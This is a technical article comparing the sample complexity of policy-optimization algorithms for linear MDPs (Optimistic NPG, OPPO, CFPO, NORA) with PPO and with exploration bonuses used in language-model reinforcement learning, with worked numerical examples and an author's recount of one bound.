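For linear MDPs, the paper states that L = d²H³, which gives a sample complexity of d²H⁶/ε³, omitting a factor of log A. Suppose d = H = 10, there are four actions, and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. With all constants and logarithms other than log A set to 1, the formulas give about 13,900 updates with a step size of 0.001. Each batch has 100,000 episodes and is used for 10 updates, so the agent collects about 1,390 batches, or 139 million episodes. The purely on-policy version needs ten times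 as many.

The main advance is the d² dependence, which is optimal and which no computationally efficient algorithm had achieved before. Earlier methods with a d²/ε² bound were not computationally efficient, and the efficient ones had an additional term of at least d⁴/ε. Liu and colleagues argue that their bound is better in the practically important case of large d and moderate ε, but they leave H out of the comparison. LSVI-UCB needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or 10 million in the example, and Optimistic NPG's bound is smaller only if d exceeds about H²/ε, which is 100 here.

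For tabular problems, the stated bound is H⁶SA/ε³. This is worse than the H³SA/ε² that Wu and colleagues achieved in 2022 with a policy optimization method designed for such problems.

### Why fresh data shrink the bonus

Splitting the batch removes the dependence between regression targets and data that invalidated OPPO's original proof. The targets for step h use V̄ₕ₊₁, which the agent computes only from groups h+1 to H. Once the policy that collected the batch is fixed, V̄ₕ₊₁ is therefore independent of group h, the data used in the regression for step h. This remains true for all m updates that share the batch, because the policy at step h+1 changes only through Q̄ₕ₊₁, which also comes from groups h+1 to H.

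The regression therefore only has to be accurate for one fixed function at a time, not for a whole class. A bonus scale β of order H√d is enough, whereas LSVI-UCB needs a β of order Hd. The number of episodes grows with the square of the bonus, so shrinking the bonus by a factor of √d reduces the dependence on d from d³ to d². The drawback is that each regression uses only 1/H of the episodes.

### Why several updates can share a batch

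After a few updates, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. This does not bias the regression, which estimates what happens after a given state and action, whatever policy chose the action. But the new policy could often visit states that the batch barely covers, where the bonuses are large, and consistency would fail.

The small step size prevents this. Q̄ is at most H, so m updates change the exponent of any action's weight by at most αmH. With α = ε/H³ and m = H/ε, this bound is 1/H. The probability of an action can then grow by a factor of at most e^(2/H), and the probability of a whole episode by at most e² ≈ 7.4. The average bonus along the new policy's path is therefore at most 7.4 times the old policy's average, whatever H is. Zanette and colleagues had already used the closeness of successive policies to keep their weights on old episodes below 2, but Optimistic NPG doesn't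 need such weights.

### Counting the powers of H

The value L = d²H³ comes from adding up the average bonuses along the policy's path. A further lemma bounds the average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) under a policy by √(d/M) after M episodes of that policy. Each group has N/H episodes, so the average is √(dH/N). Multiplying by the bonus scale H√d and adding up H steps gives

H · H√d · √(dH/N) = dH^(5/2)/√N.

Liu and colleagues' appendix has dH^(3/2)/√N at this point, which is smaller by a factor of H. In the example with N = 100,000, each group has 10,000 episodes, so the average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 0.032. The bonus scale is about 31.6, so the average bonus is 1 per step and 10 per episode. To match the appendix, the total per episode would have to be 1.

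The missing factor appears elsewhere in the paper. The proof of the main theorem bounds the same quantity by H√(L/N), whereas the consistency condition has √(L/N), and the prescribed N does not offset the extra H. If the recount is right, L is d²H⁵ and the sample complexity is d²H⁸/ε³, or about 13.9 billion episodes in the example. Both the preprint and the NeurIPS version have d²H⁶/ε³. The recount uses the paper's stated lemmas and is not a published correction.

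### General function classes

The main theorem also applies beyond linear models, since it only requires an evaluation step that meets the two conditions. In the general version, the agent has a class F of candidate Q-functions, which might be neural networks. At each step h, it keeps every candidate whose squared error on the batch is close to the smallest achievable. Q̄ₕ(s,a) is then the largest value any remaining candidate gives to that state and action. Disagreement among these candidates replaces the explicit bonus.

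Liu and colleagues assume that the function class F contains the expected reward plus next-state value for every possible value function. The algorithm then needs about d_E · log|F| · H⁶/ε³ episodes. The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which two candidates can still disagree at each new input after nearly agreeing on all the previous ones. For linear functions, d_E and log|F| are both about d, which again gives d². The general result was the first polynomial bound for policy optimization with general function classes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, because finding the largest value among all remaining candidates for every state and action is usually infeasible.

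### Removing the extra factor of 1/ε

Value-based methods need a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². Optimistic NPG needs 1/ε³ because it collects about H³ log(A)/ε batches, and each batch has to be large enough on its own. Liu and colleagues left open whether policy optimization could achieve 1/ε². Later methods achieved it by reusing old data, which brought back the covering problem.

*Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to truncation. Without truncation, the linear parts of all past Q-estimates add up to one linear function, which d numbers can describe regardless of the number of updates. The bonuses add little to this description if they change only about log K times in K episodes. A sum of truncated functions has no such short description. But truncation matters only where data are scarce,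 because elsewhere each regression step can inflate the values by no more than about 1/H.

The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that explores without regard to rewards, until every policy has at most a small chance of reaching a poorly known state. It then sets the Q-estimates in the remaining poorly known states to zero instead of truncating them. The regret is of order d²H^(7/2)√(K log A), both for fixed rewards and, with full information, for changing rewards that an adversary chooses in advance. The warm-up lasts about d²H^(7/2)√K episodes. With d = H = 10, it is shorter than the full run of K episodes only if K exceeds 100 billion.

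*Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) criticizes the warm-up for exploring irrelevant regions. Suppose the agent's first action leads to one of two environments, and one is so costly in the first half of the episode that nothing in the second half can make up for it. An agent that observes rewards soon abandons the costly environment, but the warm-up has to explore both fully.

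Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm, CFPO, replaces the warm-up with a contraction, multiplying each feature vector φ(s,a) by 1/(1 + eᵘ/K), where u is proportional to the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). For K = 10,000, this factor is 0.9999 when u is 0, about one half when u is 9.2 and 0.0001 when u is 18.4. The Q-estimates stay bounded without truncation because the features are nearly zero where data are scarce. CFPO counts losses instead of rewards, so shrinking the features is like letting the episode end early at no further loss. A policy's expected loss is therefore never higher in the contracted environment than in the real one, which preserves optimism.

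CFPO must keep the contraction factors fixed while it sums the estimates, so it updates the factors only when the determinant of Λ at some step has doubled, and each time it resets the policy to uniform. The regret is of order √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K log A), and the resets add a factor of √(dH) to the second term. This bound holds for fixed rewards and for an adversary with full information who can react to the agent.

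The table compares the bounds for linear MDPs with d = H = 10 and four actions, again with constants and other logarithms set to 1. It converts regret bounds to numbers of episodes.

| Method | Episodes needed | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (value-based) | d³H⁴/ε² | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Optimistic NPG, as stated | d²H⁶ log A/ε³ | 139 million | 139 billion |
| Optimistic NPG, recounted | d²H⁸ log A/ε³ | 13.9 billion | 13.9 trillion |
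| Sherman and colleagues | d⁴H⁷ log A/ε² | 139 billion | 13.9 trillion |
| CFPO | (√(d³H⁴) + √(dH⁵ log A))²/ε² | 19 million | 1.9 billion |
| Lower bound for any method | d²H³/ε² | 100,000 | 10 million |

A bound with a better power of ε can still be larger. The warm-up method improves on the stated bound for Optimistic NPG only when ε is below 0.001, or below 0.1 if the recount is right. CFPO has a smaller bound than Optimistic NPG at both accuracies in the table, but its bound grows with d³, so Optimistic NPG has the smaller bound when d is very large.

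Both repairs rely on linearity. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2025) gives an algorithm, NORA, that achieves 1/ε² for general function classes. Its Q-estimates approximate the Q-function of the best policy instead of the current one, so the regression targets contain a maximum over next actions. This maximum does not depend on the current policy, so the proof does not have to cover a class of policies.

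This makes the policy lag behind the estimates, which can change abruptly. NORA therefore recomputes its estimates only when they fit the accumulated data poorly, about dH log K times in K episodes, where d is now a variant of the eluder dimension. It resets the policy to uniform each time, and it takes larger steps to help the policy catch up faster. It needs about (dH⁵ log A + dH⁴ log|F|)/ε² episodes. Like the general version of Optimistic NPG, it must search a set of candidate functions for the largest value at every state and action.

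Tan and colleagues give the general version of Optimistic NPG a rate of 1/ε³ only in favourable cases and 1/ε⁴ otherwise. Liu and colleagues state no such restriction and give 1/ε⁴ as the rate for m = 1. NORA and both linear methods learn from all the data they collect, so their results do not show whether an agent that discards its old data could also achieve 1/ε².

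## How the two algorithms compare with PPO in practice

Cai and colleagues write that OPPO only adds a bonus to the Q-function, which makes it "easily implementable in practice". Liu and colleagues argue that Optimistic NPG resembles PPO because both learn from fresh data and then discard it. Neither paper reports experiments, so we have to check these claims by comparing the algorithms piece by piece and looking at later work that implemented similar ideas.

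### How PPO works

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One neural network represents the policy, and a second network, or a second output of the same one, estimates the value V of each state. The algorithm runs the current policy in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps and estimates how good each action was. It then makes several passes of gradient steps over this batch of data before collecting a new one.

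PPO works with advantages instead of Q-values. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. (The exponential update would give the same result with either.) The usual estimate combines observed rewards with the value network:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on V for the rest. With λ = 1, the intermediate values of V cancel, and only γ discounts the observed rewards.

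Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c)·Â ),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside, and c is typically 0.2. If Â = 1, raising the action's probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, and then the objective is flat. If Â = −1, lowering the probability helps until ρ reaches 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. With Â = −1 and ρ = 1.3, the two candidates are −1.3 and −1.2. The objective takes −1.3, so the gradient still lowers the probability.

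Schulman and colleagues tested ways of limiting each policy update on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy was far worse than a random one. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. But at the end of training, PPO had the highest reward in 19 games, while ACER, a method that also learns from stored older data, had the highest in 28.

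### The components side by side

| | PPO | OPPO | Optimistic NPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Gradient steps on the clipped objective, for sampled actions | Exact exponential update in every state | Exact exponential update in every state |
| Data | Latest batch, several passes | All past episodes | Latest batch, up to H/ε updates |
| Value estimate | Value network; advantages computed once per batch | Ridge regression after each episode | Ridge regression before each update |
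| Bonus | None for uncertainty; optional bonus for randomness | β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), from all past data | β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), from the latest batch |
| Policy | One neural network | Computed from all past Q-estimates | Computed from all past Q-estimates |

The entries for Optimistic NPG describe its linear MDP version. Both theoretical algorithms differ from PPO in other ways besides the bonus, and two of these differences are easy to miss.

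Cai and colleagues write that PPO solves the same penalized problem as OPPO. That is not quite true even of PPO's KL-penalty variant. OPPO penalizes KL(π_new‖π_old), while Schulman and colleagues penalize KL(π_old‖π_new). Solving the second problem exactly in one state gives

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · (1/α) / (C − Q(s,a)),

where 1/α is the weight of the penalty and the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two equally likely actions with Q-values of 6 and 4 and α = 0.5, the better action's probability becomes 0.71, against 0.73 under the exponential update. With α = 5 the gap matters more. PPO's penalty leaves the worse action a probability of about 5%, while the exponential update leaves it 0.005%. The reason is that KL(π_old‖π_new) grows without limit as the new policy abandons an action that the old one used.

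The algorithms also differ in how they reuse a batch. PPO computes its advantages once, for the old policy, and uses them in every pass. Optimistic NPG recomputes Q̄ for the current policy before each update, even when the batch is not new. Each update is therefore a separate round of evaluation and improvement, whereas PPO's passes all contribute to a single improvement of the old policy.

### How far the policy can move

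The proof for Optimistic NPG shows that any action's probability grows by at most a factor of exp(2/H) within a batch, where H is the episode length. For H = 10 this bound is about 1.22, coincidentally close to PPO's clipping threshold of 1.2. For H = 100 it falls to about 1.02, while PPO's threshold does not depend on H.

A factor of exp(2/H) per step compounds to e² ≈ 7.4 over an episode of any length H, whereas a factor of 1.2 per step allows 6.2 over 10 steps and about 83 million over 100.

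PPO does not strictly enforce even the limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio. Once the ratio for an action with a positive advantage exceeds 1.2, that action's gradient is zero and does not bring the ratio back down. Gradient steps for other actions change the same network and can raise the ratio further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is a hard limit on the size of an update.

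PPO's updates are also much larger. In the first update on one of the robotics tasks, PPO's clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy. Optimistic NPG's step sizes imply a divergence of at most 1/(8H²) over a whole batch, which is 0.00125 when H = 10.

### The cost of storing the policy

PPO's policy is a network of fixed size. Optimistic NPG's policy depends on the sum of all past Q-estimates. Because of truncation, this sum has no short formula, so the agent has to store every estimate and evaluate all of them whenever it chooses an action. Liu and colleagues call this computationally efficient, which is correct in the sense that the amount of computation is polynomial.

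Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* that running one episode with A actions takes on the order of d²HA operations for every stored estimate. For d = H = 10, four actions and the 13,900 updates that the theorem prescribes for ε = 1, choosing ten actions late in training takes about 55 million operations. OPPO has the same problem and adds one estimate per episode. The later methods that avoid truncation need far fewer operations, about 40,000 for the warm-up method by Sherman and colleagues and 4,000 for CFPO.

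Lin and colleagues, who include Csaba Szepesvári from the Optimistic NPG paper, replace the stored estimates with an explicit policy:

πₕ(a|s) ∝ exp( x(s,a) · θₕ ),

where x(s,a) is a known list of dₓ policy features. After each exponential update, the algorithm fits θₕ by regression so that x·θₕ matches the updated exponents as closely as possible. It does this on a small set of state-action pairs, chosen so that a good fit there implies a good fit everywhere. An episode then costs dₓHA operations, or 400 in the example if dₓ = 10. The short description of the policy also removes the covering problem, without a warm-up phase or contracted features.

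The algorithm also replaces the explicit bonus with noise. It fits the Q-function by gradient descent and adds Gaussian noise to every step, a technique called Langevin Monte Carlo. The noise moves the fit only a little where data are plentiful, because the regression loss is steep there, but it can move the fit a long way where data are scarce. A single noisy fit is optimistic about a given action only with some constant probability, so the algorithm repeats the procedure about d times and takes the largest value.

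Lin and colleagues prove that the agent needs about (d⁴ + d²dₓ)H⁴/ε² episodes if it keeps all its data, and about d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ if it uses only fresh data. For d = dₓ = H = 10 and ε = 1, these are 110 million and 1 trillion episodes. Replacing the noise with the usual bonus would reduce the first number to 11 million, so in theory the noise, which is the more practical exploration method, needs 10 times as many episodes. Lin and colleagues obtain the same rates when they replace the exponential update with one that multiplies each probability by 1 plus the step size times the estimated advantage. This suggests that the direction of PPO's KL penalty matters little when steps are small.

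The main weakness is the assumption that the policy features can reproduce the algorithm's Q-estimates in every state. Those estimates are not linear in φ because of the truncation and the maximum. If the best fit is off by e, the bound on the final policy's loss grows by about 2H(1 + √dₓ)e. With H = dₓ = 10, an error of 0.01 in Q-values that range up to 10 adds 0.83 to the bound.

### Experiments with the explicit policy

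Lin and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two small problems that are approximately linear MDPs, using 600 episodes and 20 random seeds. On a random MDP with 15 states and 5 actions, the explicit policy caught up with a version that stores all Q-estimates within about 100 episodes. Both ended up performing much better than a value-based method with the same kind of noise. On Deep Sea, a grid version of the combination lock, all three performed about equally well.

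The 10 × 10 Deep Sea grid is a weak test of exploration, though. A random policy has about a 69% chance of finding the reward within 600 episodes, because reaching it takes only nine correct moves in a row. On a 15 × 15 grid, that chance is under 4%. Lin and colleagues compared the algorithm with a copy without noise on this larger grid, and found that the noise raised average returns at the smaller numbers of features they tried.

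The Atari version replaces the linear functions with neural networks, fits the policy on recently visited states, and uses one noisy fit instead of d. None of the guarantees cover this version. Over 10 million steps and five runs per game, it matched or beat PPO when learning from fresh data. When learning from stored data, it matched or beat DQN, a standard value-based method, in most games. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

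The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm because Lin and colleagues tuned its step size, noise level and one other setting, trying three values for each, while PPO and DQN used recommended or default settings.

The theorem for Optimistic NPG also calls for much larger batches than PPO used in practice. On Atari, PPO ran 8 copies of a game for 128 steps at a time, so each batch had 1,024 steps and the whole run had about 9,800 batches. With d = H = 10 and ε = 1, a single batch of Optimistic NPG has 100,000 episodes of 10 steps, so ten batches would contain about as many steps as the entire PPO run.

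### PPO without a bonus

Most uses of PPO include no bonus for uncertainty, so only part of the theory applies to them. The exact regret formula from the analysis of OPPO still holds, as does the mirror-descent bound for an exponential update. But without the bonus, the theory no longer guarantees that the prediction error along the best policy's path stays at or below zero.

On the combination lock, the prediction error accounts for the entire loss. Until the agent sees the reward, its Q-estimates are all 0, so its policy is already optimal under them. But the true reward at the last step of the correct path is 1, so the prediction error under the best policy is 1 in every episode. For an algorithm without a bonus, a proof can rule this out only by assuming coverage.

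PPO's optional entropy bonus rewards random behaviour, and Schulman and colleagues recommend it for exploration. The bonus does not help on the lock, because a uniform policy already has the highest possible entropy. The Atari budget of 10 million steps allows 500,000 attempts at the 20-step lock, which gives a uniform policy about a 38% chance of reaching the reward at least once. On a 40-step lock, the same budget gives it a chance of about one in 4.4 million.

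Adding a bonus to a policy gradient method doesn't always solve the problem either. In their 2020 paper on PC-PG, Agarwal and colleagues tested random network distillation, a popular bonus that measures novelty by how badly a network predicts the output of a fixed random network. In the settings they chose, methods with this bonus did not reliably find the best policy, whereas PC-PG did well. They point to catastrophic forgetting as one difficulty. As a region becomes familiar, its bonus disappears and the agent trains elsewhere, so the policy network can forget how to reach that region. PC-PG avoids this because its policy cover keeps the earlier policies.

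### Language models

Reinforcement learning for a language model starts from a pretrained policy, while the algorithms in both papers Jin co-wrote start from a uniform one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform policy would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough for sampling to find some of them, which provides part of the coverage that the early proofs assumed.

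The theory captures only part of the benefit of starting from a pretrained model. The mirror-descent bound depends on the divergence between the starting policy and the best one. For a uniform policy over 100,000 tokens, this divergence is up to log 100,000 ≈ 11.5 per step. If the pretrained model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.69. The larger part of the regret bound, which comes from the bonuses, does not change.

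Pretraining leaves gaps on hard problems. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered 1.5% of single attempts correctly on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In 16 attempts, it found a correct answer to only 8.4% of the problems. This matters for GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and computes each advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every response is wrong, all advantages are zero. Like the agent on the lock, the model then has no reward to learn from, and it learns only to stay close to its starting point.

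Dai and colleagues first tried converting each response into a short code and giving a bonus to rare codes, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts carried little information. Their method, curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), uses two other signals. For GRPO, the bonus is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, so responses with less probable tokens earn more. For PPO, they train several value estimates on different subsets of the data and use their standard deviation as the bonus. They prove that in a linear MDP this standard deviation is a consistent estimate of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the uncertainty term in the bonus of LSVI-UCB, OPPO and Optimistic NPG.

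The experiments used about 17,000 training problems and four mathematics benchmarks for testing. The first bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. With 16 value estimates, PPO's average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two estimates gave almost no gain. These gains are modest. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain of about 2.5 points in single-attempt accuracy there is less than one problem.

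The gain for GRPO also depended on how the bonus weight changed during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then abruptly dropped it to zero. OPPO needs no schedule because its bonus shrinks as data accumulate.

CDE's bonus for PPO is weaker than OPPO's theoretical bonus in two ways. In OPPO, the bonus also affects earlier actions through the Q-estimates. CDE adds its bonus to each token's advantage after computing that advantage, so the bonus doesn't affect earlier tokens. CDE also caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the advantage's size, to stop the model from trading correctness for novelty. If every attempt has failed and the value estimates correctly predict failure, the advantage is zero, so the capped bonus is zero too.
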